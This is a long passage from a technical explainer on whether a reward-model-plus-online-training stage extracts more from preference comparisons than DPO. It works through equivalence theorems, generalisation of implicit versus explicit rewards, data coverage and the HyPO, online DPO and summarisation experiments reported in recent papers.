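So far, the argument shows that the online stage can't capture more information than the comparisons contain, but not that it can't capture more than DPO. The inequality limits both the reward model and the DPO policy to the information in the dataset, but it doesn't compare them with each other. If DPO retained four of the six kilobytes and the reward model retained five, the inequality would hold and the online stage could still capture more than DPO. To rule this out, one has to show that DPO loses no more information than the reward model does.

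### When the two routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove this for an idealised case. Their proof uses the fact that any policy can double as a reward model, with the log-probability of a response as its score. Their Theorem 2.2 assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the functions that policies produce in this way. It also assumes exact optimisation, sets $\beta = 1$, and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Under these assumptions,

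$$\hat\pi_{\text{direct}} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] + H(\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi_{\text{direct}}$ is the policy fitted directly to the comparisons, $\hat r$ is the fitted reward model and $H$ is entropy.

In the proof, both routes start by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same function. The fitted reward of a response therefore equals its log-probability under the directly fitted policy. The online stage then trains towards the policy whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the reward. The exponential of a log-probability is the probability itself, so the online stage ends at the policy that the direct route already found.

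Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy and gives the same result for DPO under one more assumption, a realisable optimum. This means that the model can represent the policies that minimise the preference loss over all possible policies, with or without the reference term. A limited model might not meet this assumption, because it might be able to represent the reference policy and the fitted reward separately but not the DPO solution, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of that reward.

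Neither theorem requires the dataset to be large or to cover the responses the policy will generate. Both therefore apply to the developer's 50,000 comparisons as well as to unlimited data, provided the other assumptions hold.

A related result needs no assumption about matching classes. SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, treats a human-written answer as the chosen response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues show that for a simplified version of SPIN with a linear loss, the average update equals that of ordinary SFT, because the updates that push down the model's own samples cancel out on average. For example, if a policy writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, training pushes A down three times as often as B, but each push on B is three times as strong.

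### The same answer by both routes

A single pair of responses illustrates the equality numerically. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 75 prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then higher than B's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, because $\sigma(\ln 3) = 0.75$. Suppose also that the reference policy generates A and B equally often.

On the reward-model route, the fitted reward is 1.10 for A and 0 for B. With $\beta = 1$, the average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.55 if the policy stays at choosing A 50% of the time, 0.69 at 75% and 0.41 at 100%. The best policy chooses A 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1.

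DPO gets there without the reward. Its loss is lowest when the difference in implicit rewards is $\ln 3$, and starting from even odds, that difference is $\beta$ times the log of the policy's odds. So

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(\ln 3)/\beta} = 3^{1/\beta},$$

which is again 3 to 1 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, both routes give odds of $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. If the reference policy had favoured B by 100 to 1, both would give about 590 to 1.

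The online policy could sample A and B a million times to reach this answer. More samples would make the calculation more accurate, but the 3 would still come from the 100 people.

### Exact optimisation

With ordinary preference data, an exact optimum may not exist. If each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to fit every label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. The final model then depends on when training stops and the path it took.

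Many policies also tend to fit the same comparisons equally well. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* restates the theorems for sets of optimal policies and shows that the two routes have the same set. But a training run produces only one policy from that set, so the two methods can still arrive at different policies, which may differ on prompts and responses that the comparisons don't cover.

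The later version also notes that optimisation is equally imperfect in both arms of its experiments, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them. This is reasonable for those experiments, because both arms use the DPO loss with the same settings, but the argument is weaker for comparisons between DPO and PPO, which fail in different ways.

Shi and colleagues examine how methods with the same optimal policy differ during training. They show that online DPO can approximately follow the gradient of the KL-regularised objective if it uses a mixture of pairs known as PILAF sampling. In some pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a version pulled back towards it. The approximation gets worse as rewards get larger. In experiments on a GPT-2 model with 774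 million parameters, they multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and reinforcement learning gained a clear advantage over online DPO when the multiplier was 4.

### Models that cannot represent the truth

The assumption about what the models can represent matters more. Shi and colleagues still assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons, but examine what happens when the models cannot represent the true reward, the optimal policy, or both. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

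| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; the reward-model route may not |
| **Policy cannot** | The reward-model route finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either can win; if the classes match, the two are equal and online DPO can beat both |

One of their examples shows how DPO can do worse. A prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal policy would divide almost all its probability between A and B, for a score of 11.6. The model can't do this because its log-probability for C is always midway between those for A and B, which can differ by at most 4.

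Reinforcement learning on the true reward makes one of the good responses rare. It ends with A at 87%, C at 12% and B at 2% (or with A and B swapped), and scores 9.9. DPO leaves each response at one third and scores 8.0, because the preferences for A over C and for B over C push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, and the tie between A and B keeps it in the middle. Online DPO with PILAF sampling also ends with each response at one third, even with labels that follow people's true preferences.

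Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. A reward model that has to score C midway between A and B fits the comparisons best by giving all three the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to learn from and stays at 8.0, while an unrestricted DPO policy reaches 11.6.

It's not obvious which of these cases is closer to practice. Shi and colleagues argue that, at equal size, the policy is more likely to fall short. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. To choose the first word well, a policy has to account for the reward of every answer that could follow and how likely the reference policy is to write it. But developers don't always use equal sizes. InstructGPT's reward model was about a thirtieth the size of its largest policy.

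In their GPT-2 experiments, reinforcement learning beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect. Online DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and only the reward model's last block and output layer could learn. It also did better when they restricted both models, though they attribute this to a particularly weak reward model. None of these comparisons included offline DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about a single offline stage.

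### How online DPO can beat both

When neither model can represent the truth, the two routes are still equal if the reward model can represent exactly the functions that DPO's implicit reward can, because both then find the same imperfect reward. But another example from Shi and colleagues shows that online DPO can do better than either.

The restrictions on the policy are the same as before, but now A has a reward of 24, B of 12 and C of 0. The policy must rank C between A and B, so if it ranks A first, it ranks C above B, even though B has the higher reward. Offline DPO and the reward-model route both end with A at about 59%, C at 28% and B at 13%, for a score of 15.6. Online DPO ends with A at 87%, C at 12% and B at 2%, for a score of 20.3.

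The gain comes from how much each pair counts. In offline training, the three pairs count equally, and the comparison of B with C keeps pulling the policy away from A. In online training, the pairs come from the policy's own responses, and the policy produces B less and less often. By the end, fewer than 2% of the pairs with two different responses compare B with C, so the one preference that the policy can't satisfy hardly affects it.

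This is consistent with the data processing argument. Unlimited comparisons already determine how often people prefer each response to every other, and online training only reweights those preference rates. The two policies also have the same ranking accuracy, two pairs out of three. A developer with unlimited comparisons could get the same effect from the fixed dataset by weighting each pair by how often the current policy would generate it.

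The example also depends on who labels the new pairs. Shi and colleagues' online DPO labels them with people's true preferences. If the developer instead used her own reward model's predictions as labels, with the same restrictions, the offline DPO policy would already fit them perfectly, and its score would stay at 15.6. If her original comparisons were limited, as real ones are, true labels on new pairs would be new judgements. The example therefore only weakly supports the idea that online training extracts more from the same labels.

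If the classes don't match, either route can produce the better policy, sometimes by luck. In one construction, the reward model can represent only a single function, which wrongly scores A above B and fits the comparisons worse than DPO's implicit reward does. The reward model still produces the better policy, with a score of 0.73 against DPO's 0.67, because scoring A above B happens to reduce the probability of the bad response.

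All of these results assume that some true reward exists. Swamy and colleagues make the same assumption in their theorems but acknowledge that it is unreasonable for data pooled across many raters. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. DPO and the reward model therefore both miss the cycle, and an online stage that uses this reward model can't recover it. A model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner could learn the cycle.

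### What changes with new labels

If both methods have the same labels, prompts and starting checkpoint, any advantage of the online stage must come from making better use of the comparisons. Even redundant samples might help, in the way that, in an example from Swamy and colleagues, filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier although the original clues already determine the solution. They found little evidence of this in their own test, and instead favour the explanation that the reward model is easier to learn than the policy.

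The argument doesn't apply to a stage that brings in new labels, such as those behind a downloaded reward model. If the developer collects the new labels herself, sampling also affects which questions she asks people. A label she can predict with 99% confidence carries only about 0.08 bits, whereas one she considers 50/50 can carry a full bit. Once the policy has stopped writing rude answers, she would learn very little from another 10,000 comparisons of polite answers with rude ones, and could learn much more from comparisons between the answers it now writes. She could then add those labels to the original 50,000 and run offline DPO on the whole set.

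## Why a reward model may learn more than DPO from the same comparisons

The equivalence theorems imply that fitting a reward model to comparisons and then training a policy against it produces the same policy as running DPO on those comparisons. When Swamy and colleagues tried this with real models, online training did better. They think this is because judging an answer can be simpler than producing one, so a reward model can learn more than a policy from the same comparisons. If so, the extraction reading is true for at least some tasks.

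### Judging and producing

Some tasks have a generation-verification gap, which means that the function that scores answers is simpler than any policy that reliably produces high-scoring ones. In a maze, for example, anyone can check that a finished route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Swamy and colleagues note that a reward model could learn to score routes from comparisons of successful routes with failed ones, whereas a policy would need examples that settle the best direction at every cell.

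Language models face a similar difficulty because they write one token at a time. To follow the KL-regularised objective, a policy has to multiply the reference policy's probability for each next token $y_t$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(q^*/\beta)$, where

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)\big]$$

and the average runs over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response after that token. Suppose good answers have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy finishes well 10% of the time after opening with "Yes" and 50% of the time after "No", then $q^*$ is 0.77 for "Yes" and 0.93 for "No", and the policy should make "No" five times as likely, relative to "Yes", as it was before. A reward model doesn't need to learn any of this. DPO does, because it has no separate place to store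 a score for the finished answer and has to express every preference through these token-by-token adjustments.

Reward models are often as large as the policy, which is an obvious objection to this argument. In the experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the two are the same network apart from the last layer, so there are as many possible reward models to search through as policies. They reply that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions from relatively few examples, even when they could represent much more complicated ones. Researchers disagree about why this happens, but if it holds here, the number of comparisons needed depends on how simple the target is, not on the size of the network.

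On this account, the online route first learns a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but aren't optimal for any simple reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that the online route gives the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly within the smaller set, provided the policy can represent the optimum for every simple reward model. The theorem doesn't show that the smaller set contains better policies, which depends on whether people's preferences follow a simple rule.

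### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After SFT, they ran offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online method, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries as a new preference pair. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same settings. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The win rates, in per cent, are averages over three training runs.

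| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between one pass of offline DPO and online DPO from the SFT model, because both take the same number of training steps and use the SFT model as the reference policy. Online DPO's win rate is about six points higher at both model sizes. With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the gain is probably real, but the difference between the two online runs of the larger model is too small to mean much.

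Running online DPO after offline DPO adds 9.6 points for the smaller model, 7.1 more than a second offline pass adds. This comparison is less clean because the online stage uses the DPO model as its new reference policy, so the trained model can drift further from the SFT model. An earlier version of the paper partly addresses this by scoring the policies on how well they fit the preference comparisons, minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The online stage improved this score too, which also makes it less likely that the gain comes from a quirk of GPT-4o's judging.

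This arm is online only in a loose sense. To save computation, Swamy and colleagues sampled all the summaries once, from the starting policy, instead of refreshing them during training. Under Lanchantin and colleagues' definition, this is offline training on the starting policy's own responses. The experiment therefore compares two fixed datasets, one with human labels on summaries from various sources and the other with a reward model's labels on the best and worst of the policy's own summaries.

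### Other explanations for the gain

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations, including Tang and colleagues' conclusion that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves. They answer it with the data processing argument, not an experiment. But that argument doesn't rule out the effect in Shi and colleagues' example of online DPO, where new samples helped by changing how much each pair counted.

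Another possible explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy on responses that the comparisons don't cover. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between DPO and online methods but doubt that it explains all of it. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without any reference policy. The two arms of Swamy and colleagues' own experiment also use the same form of regularisation.

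Online training might also face an easier optimisation problem. The shared loss function makes this less likely, but extra samples could still make a good policy easier to find, even if they were redundant in principle. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the number of posts in the online stage. More samples of the same kind helped little, raising the win rate from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

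Reward models might instead be better at using comparisons from many different sources. Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing the human data with pairs of summaries from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO won 56.8% of the time, online DPO from the SFT model 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model 65.2%. Since the last of these still did much better than offline DPO, they conclude that varied data isn't the explanation.

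The middle result fits poorly with their explanation. Offline DPO was already training on the SFT model's own summaries in this experiment, and using the reward model to label more of them added only two points, which could be chance. If reward models simply learn more from comparisons, the gain should have been clear here too. Some of the six-point gain in the main experiment therefore probably came from training on the model's own summaries. The jump to 65.2% suggests that the reward model had learned something the DPO model hadn't, but Swamy and colleagues don't report a second pass of offline DPO for this dataset, so part of the jump may come from longer training.

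The last alternative is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a DPO model's implicit reward, and the log-probabilities of a policy fitted directly to the comparisons without a reference policy. For the smaller models, the average likelihood given to the preferred summary in held-out human comparisons was 0.593 for the ordinary reward model, 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.567 for the policy without a reference. These numbers are hard to interpret because a small $\beta$ can keep DPO's predictions near 0.5 even when it ranks the pair correctly. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids that problem because it depends only on the ranking. For large enough $n$, the ordinary reward model picked the best summaries, followed by the policy without a reference and then DPO's implicit reward.

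Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, though they don't reject it. The ordinary reward model already did better than DPO on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, and that advantage needs to be explained before its advantage on unfamiliar ones. The same test also gives some support to the generation reading. When a DPO model generated several summaries and its own implicit reward selected one, the win rate improved, so the implicit reward could pick out better summaries than the model ordinarily produced. The separate reward model's selections were even better.

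### Tests designed to close the gap

If the gain comes from judging being simpler than producing, it should disappear when judging is no longer simpler. Testing this first requires some reason to think that judging is simpler in ordinary summarisation. Nobody can directly measure the simplest circuit for either task, so Swamy and colleagues used model size as a stand-in. They had reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters choose among summaries from small and large policies. The size of the reward model made almost no difference, but a larger policy produced clearly better summaries.

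This suggests that a 1.4-billion-parameter model is large enough to judge short summaries. It is weaker evidence about how complicated the best policy is, because larger models write better for many reasons, including what they learned in pretraining. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models led to better policies in their simulations, although the smallest had only 3 million parameters.

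In their first test, Swamy and colleagues shortened the summaries to two words. If a response is a single token, a policy can turn scores directly into probabilities without planning ahead, so generating a good response should be about as easy as judging one. Two-word summaries come close to this case. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries, and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The SFT model won 6.3% of the time, offline DPO won 21.9%, and DPO followed by an online stage won 23.2%. The online stage added just over one point, compared with almost ten for the longer summaries.

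Their account predicts this, but shortening the summaries made them easier to cover with data as well as easier to write. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so 93,000 pairs cover a much larger share of what the policy might write. If poor coverage causes the gap on full-length summaries, the gap should also shrink on two-word ones.

The second test made judging harder. Swamy and colleagues replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words in a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. The models never see the reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post, and a model with that knowledge could write it out, so judging and producing should be about equally hard. Offline DPO scored 0.354, compared with 0.352 after the extra online stage and 0.358 after a second offline pass. The online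 stage didn't improve the score, although the second offline pass shows that a small improvement was still possible.

This test is harder to interpret. A reward model can't reliably predict overlap with a text it has never seen, so its labels were probably poor. We would expect the same failure under any theory in which online training depends on a good reward model. Shi and colleagues cite the result as support for another explanation, that online DPO can't help much when the policy can't represent the optimum. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to falsify their hypothesis, which is fair, since their tests make it plausible but don't distinguish it from the main competing explanations.

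### How many comparisons each method needs

Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can need far fewer comparisons than DPO in at least one artificial task. Both models can represent the right answer, so the difference comes entirely from having limited data. A response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and its true reward is

$$r^*(a, b) = \beta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, f_i(a) + g(a, b)\Big).$$

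Here $f_1, \dots, f_d$ are numerical features of the first token. Only $k$ of the weights $w_i$ are non-zero, so most of these features don't affect the reward. The term $g(a, b)$ is a single feature of the complete response. To simplify the problem, Shi and colleagues give both models the correct weights for the second token and ask how well each can learn the weights for the first.

The reward model has an easy target because it only needs to identify the $k$ features that affect the reward. DPO trains a policy, whose score for $a$ must also include the reward likely to follow $a$. That later reward depends on what the reference policy tends to generate next, and in this construction it makes all $d$ features relevant, so DPO has to learn a dense target even though the reward is sparse.

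Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward difference between paired responses. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, while DPO's is at least on the order of $d/n$. If $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 10$, and we ignore constants, then with 50,000 comparisons the reward model's error is at most 0.041 and DPO's is at least 0.082.

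The advantage is not guaranteed to last as the dataset grows. At 500,000 comparisons, the same formulas give at most 0.013 for the reward model and at least 0.008 for DPO, so we can no longer tell from them which is better. The two bounds cross at $n = d^2/(k \log d)$, or about 200,000 comparisons in this example. Shi and colleagues also prove a separation in the quality of the final policies, but the bound for the policy trained with the reward model improves only with the fourth root of $n$. If we also ignore the factors that depend on the geometry of the data, that separation ends at about 15,000 comparisons.

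The proof also relies on a training method that penalises non-zero weights, which helps the reward model find a sparse solution. Developers don't normally train reward models this way, though ordinary training may also favour sparse solutions, but more weakly. The result also depends on responses being generated token by token. In a simpler linear model that treats each response as a single item, the reward model and DPO have the same target and need the same amount of data.

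In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better, or which was safer, and found that an ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the amount of data fell. In the earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues instead found that the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they reduced the summarisation dataset. They expect the gap to vanish with unlimited comparisons and suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to specify the best policy. That may be right, but their explanation allows the gap either to shrink or to stay constant over the range tested, so observing either result gives it little support.

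### How implicit rewards generalise

Rafailov and colleagues called for a fuller study of whether DPO generalises to unfamiliar data as well as an explicit reward model does, though their early results suggested that DPO policies generalised about as well as PPO ones. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) studied how well the rewards, rather than the policies, generalise. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

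On familiar data, explicit and implicit rewards did about equally well, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model was ahead in more than 90% of runs, by about three percentage points on average and seven at most. For example, after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 68.1% on the other datasets with an explicit reward and 63.2% with an implicit one.

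Lin and colleagues also checked whether this difference affects the trained policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds of DPO on its own responses to new prompts. One version used an explicit reward model fitted to UltraFeedback to label the responses, and the other used the DPO model's implicit reward. Neither version received new preference judgements. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4.

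| Source of labels for the new responses | After offline DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

This is unusually direct evidence on the difference between extraction and generation. Training the model on its own rankings added one point, which fits the generation explanation. Using the explicit reward model's rankings instead added nearly three more points, which suggests that the reward model extracted something from the comparisons that DPO did not. The evidence comes from one small model and one benchmark, and the reported results don't include variation between runs.

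Lin and colleagues mention the conjecture that implicit rewards do worse because DPO has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues dispute this. In their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, DPO learned to judge routes without learning to produce them, and its implicit reward was slightly more accurate on unseen pairs than an explicit reward model, which scored 98.0%. This challenges Swamy and colleagues' account, which treats fitting an implicit reward as equivalent to learning the generator. The experiment shows that a generation-verification gap isn't enough to make implicit rewards worse, though one artificial task can't show that the difficulty of producing answers never matters.

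Razin and colleagues instead blame the way DPO ties rewards to particular words. An explicit reward model scores the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. If one holds the representations fixed, a training step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle,$$

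where $h$ is the representation and the brackets measure alignment. A paraphrase of the chosen response has a similar representation, so its score rises too. The corresponding formula for the implicit reward also depends on whether the two responses use the same tokens. Where the tokens differ, training can push the paraphrase's score down, because making "certainly" more likely at some point in a sentence can make "sure" less likely there.

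They prove an extreme version for one-token answers with fixed representations. In that setting, DPO adjusts only the output weights of tokens that appear in the training pairs, so its accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, while an explicit reward model can still rank them by meaning. This conflicts with the reasoning behind the two-word test, which assumes that the difference between the methods disappears when answers are very short. But most of the words in a two-word summary would already have appeared in the training data.

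Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. They wrote four responses of each kind for training, then paraphrased them for testing. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so learning to prefer one way of agreeing had lowered the reward of other ways of agreeing.

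The effect is smaller in real preference datasets, where wording varies much more. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French and Spanish, explicit reward models usually ranked them more accurately than implicit ones. The researchers think the same weakness explains the ten-point gap on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, because new responses tend to express familiar qualities in different words. Explicit reward models also separated good and bad responses by a wider margin relative to the spread of their scores. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this helps reinforcement learning.

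When the subject changed as well as the wording, the reward model's advantage often disappeared or reversed, as in the maths and code tests after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues also found hints of this. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, their smallest model scored 73.6% on a set of reasoning comparisons with the implicit reward and 62.0% with the explicit one. The explicit reward scored higher on the same comparisons after training on either of the other two datasets. A developer who plans to use her reward model on requests very different from those in her comparisons can't assume that it has learned more than DPO, and should first test both on a small labelled sample of the new requests.

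## Responses that the preference data never show

A preference dataset contains two responses to each prompt, or at most a handful, out of the vast number a model could write. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the responses the policy may produce. DPO's loss includes only the responses in the dataset, so where coverage is poor, policies that fit the comparisons equally well can behave very differently.

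### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data compare only A with B. Nine in ten judges prefer A. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes A nine times as likely as B, as policies P and Q both do.

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
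| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Policy Q | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

P moves probability from B to A, as the developer wanted. Q moves probability from both A and B to C, which no judge has seen, and leaves A with less than a quarter of its original probability. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation covers every response, but here the loss enforces it only through the ratio of A's probability to B's.

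An online stage would distinguish between the two policies, because the reward model would have to score Q's samples, 90% of which are C. If it gives A a reward of 2.2 and B and C a reward of 0, the KL-regularised objective is 1.29 for P and −0.98 for Q. C is missing from the reward model's training data too, so its score for C is an extrapolation, but it would have to rate C about a point higher than A for Q to have the higher objective. The KL penalty requires no extrapolation, because it depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the sampled text.

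The loss doesn't steer DPO towards Q in particular. If the model kept a separate score for each response, training would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. The policy would end at 78% A, 9% B and 13% C. But a neural network shares its parameters across responses, so an update for A and B also changes C's score, and the loss doesn't depend on the size of that change.

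### The coverage that each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs much better coverage than online training does. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference policy and that the learned reward, explicit or implicit, is accurate on average for such responses, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. DPO then needs global coverage, which means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

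$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy $\pi$. Online training needs only local coverage, which is the same condition with a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For online training the shortfall is at most the order of $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never the larger of the two constants.

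Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In the proof, the reference policy gives zero probability to the third of three responses, and the best policy divides all its probability between the other two. Suppose that DPO learns implicit rewards for those two that are slightly too low. Their probabilities then add up to, say, 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. A very small reward error is enough to cause this, whereas an earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues required arbitrarily large errors.

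Online training avoids this because developers can limit a reward model's output, and they routinely clip or normalise it. DPO's implicit reward has no such natural limit. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference can raise the average reward by at most $2R$. Beyond a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$, the KL penalty would outweigh that gain, so the best policy stays within that limit, which is 20 when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

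Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so the penalty is never literally infinite. But $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. A response of 50 tokens, each with a 10% chance, has a probability of $10^{-50}$, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{50}$ and DPO's guarantee worthless in practice. The online guarantee may not be much better. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference and still make a rare response exponentially more likely than the reference does.

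The theorem also describes what the DPO loss permits, which may be much worse than what training produces. Tang and colleagues tested the coverage hypothesis experimentally and concluded that coverage alone could not explain the gap between online and offline training.

### Online samples without labels

If poor coverage hurts DPO by letting the policy drift, the developer may not need a reward model to fix it. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

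$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

HyPO calculates the DPO loss on the fixed preference pairs and estimates the KL divergence from unlabeled responses that the current policy generates. In the example with A, B and C, it would rank P above Q without using any judgment of whether C is good.

They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs for each result.

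| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Win rates for the smaller model varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so its four-point gain is less certain than the larger model's six-point gain. In another experiment, DPO and HyPO were each used to train the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark of open-ended requests, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

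HyPO's online samples have no human or reward-model judgements, so they add no information about preferences. Any gain over DPO comes from keeping the policy near the reference model on responses the comparisons don't cover. A developer who saw the same improvement after a PPO stage might easily attribute it to the model having learned more about what people want.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, so better regularisation doesn't fully explain PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better, which is close to the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour.

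### Where the good responses lie

Poor coverage can also leave the best responses out of the data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that when fresh samples are scored by a reward model trained on the same offline comparisons, their benefit depends mainly on whether the reference policy already tends to write high-reward responses.

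The clearest experiments by Tajwar and colleagues use response length as an artificial preference because it can be measured exactly. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the reference policy rarely produced the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the reference policy produced often. A third task again rewarded short responses, but the team cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to much shorter lengths, so the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output.

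For each task, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons and ran PPO on batches of 64 to 256 newly sampled responses. Each update used 64 responses, so with larger batches PPO trained on staler samples. When short responses were best, fresher samples produced shorter responses after the same number of updates, and the advantage was larger with the altered data. When the average length was best, freshness made almost no difference. Similarly, online DPO did clearly better than offline DPO when the target was far from the reference policy's typical responses, and about equally well when it was close.

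Repeated sampling and training can reach unusual responses gradually. A policy that normally writes about 200 words will almost never write 20, but it will sometimes write 150. Once training has made 150 common, some samples will have 100, and so on. The original comparisons may already have taught the model that shorter is better, in which case the gain fits the generation reading. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, this process can't start if no sample is better than the rest.

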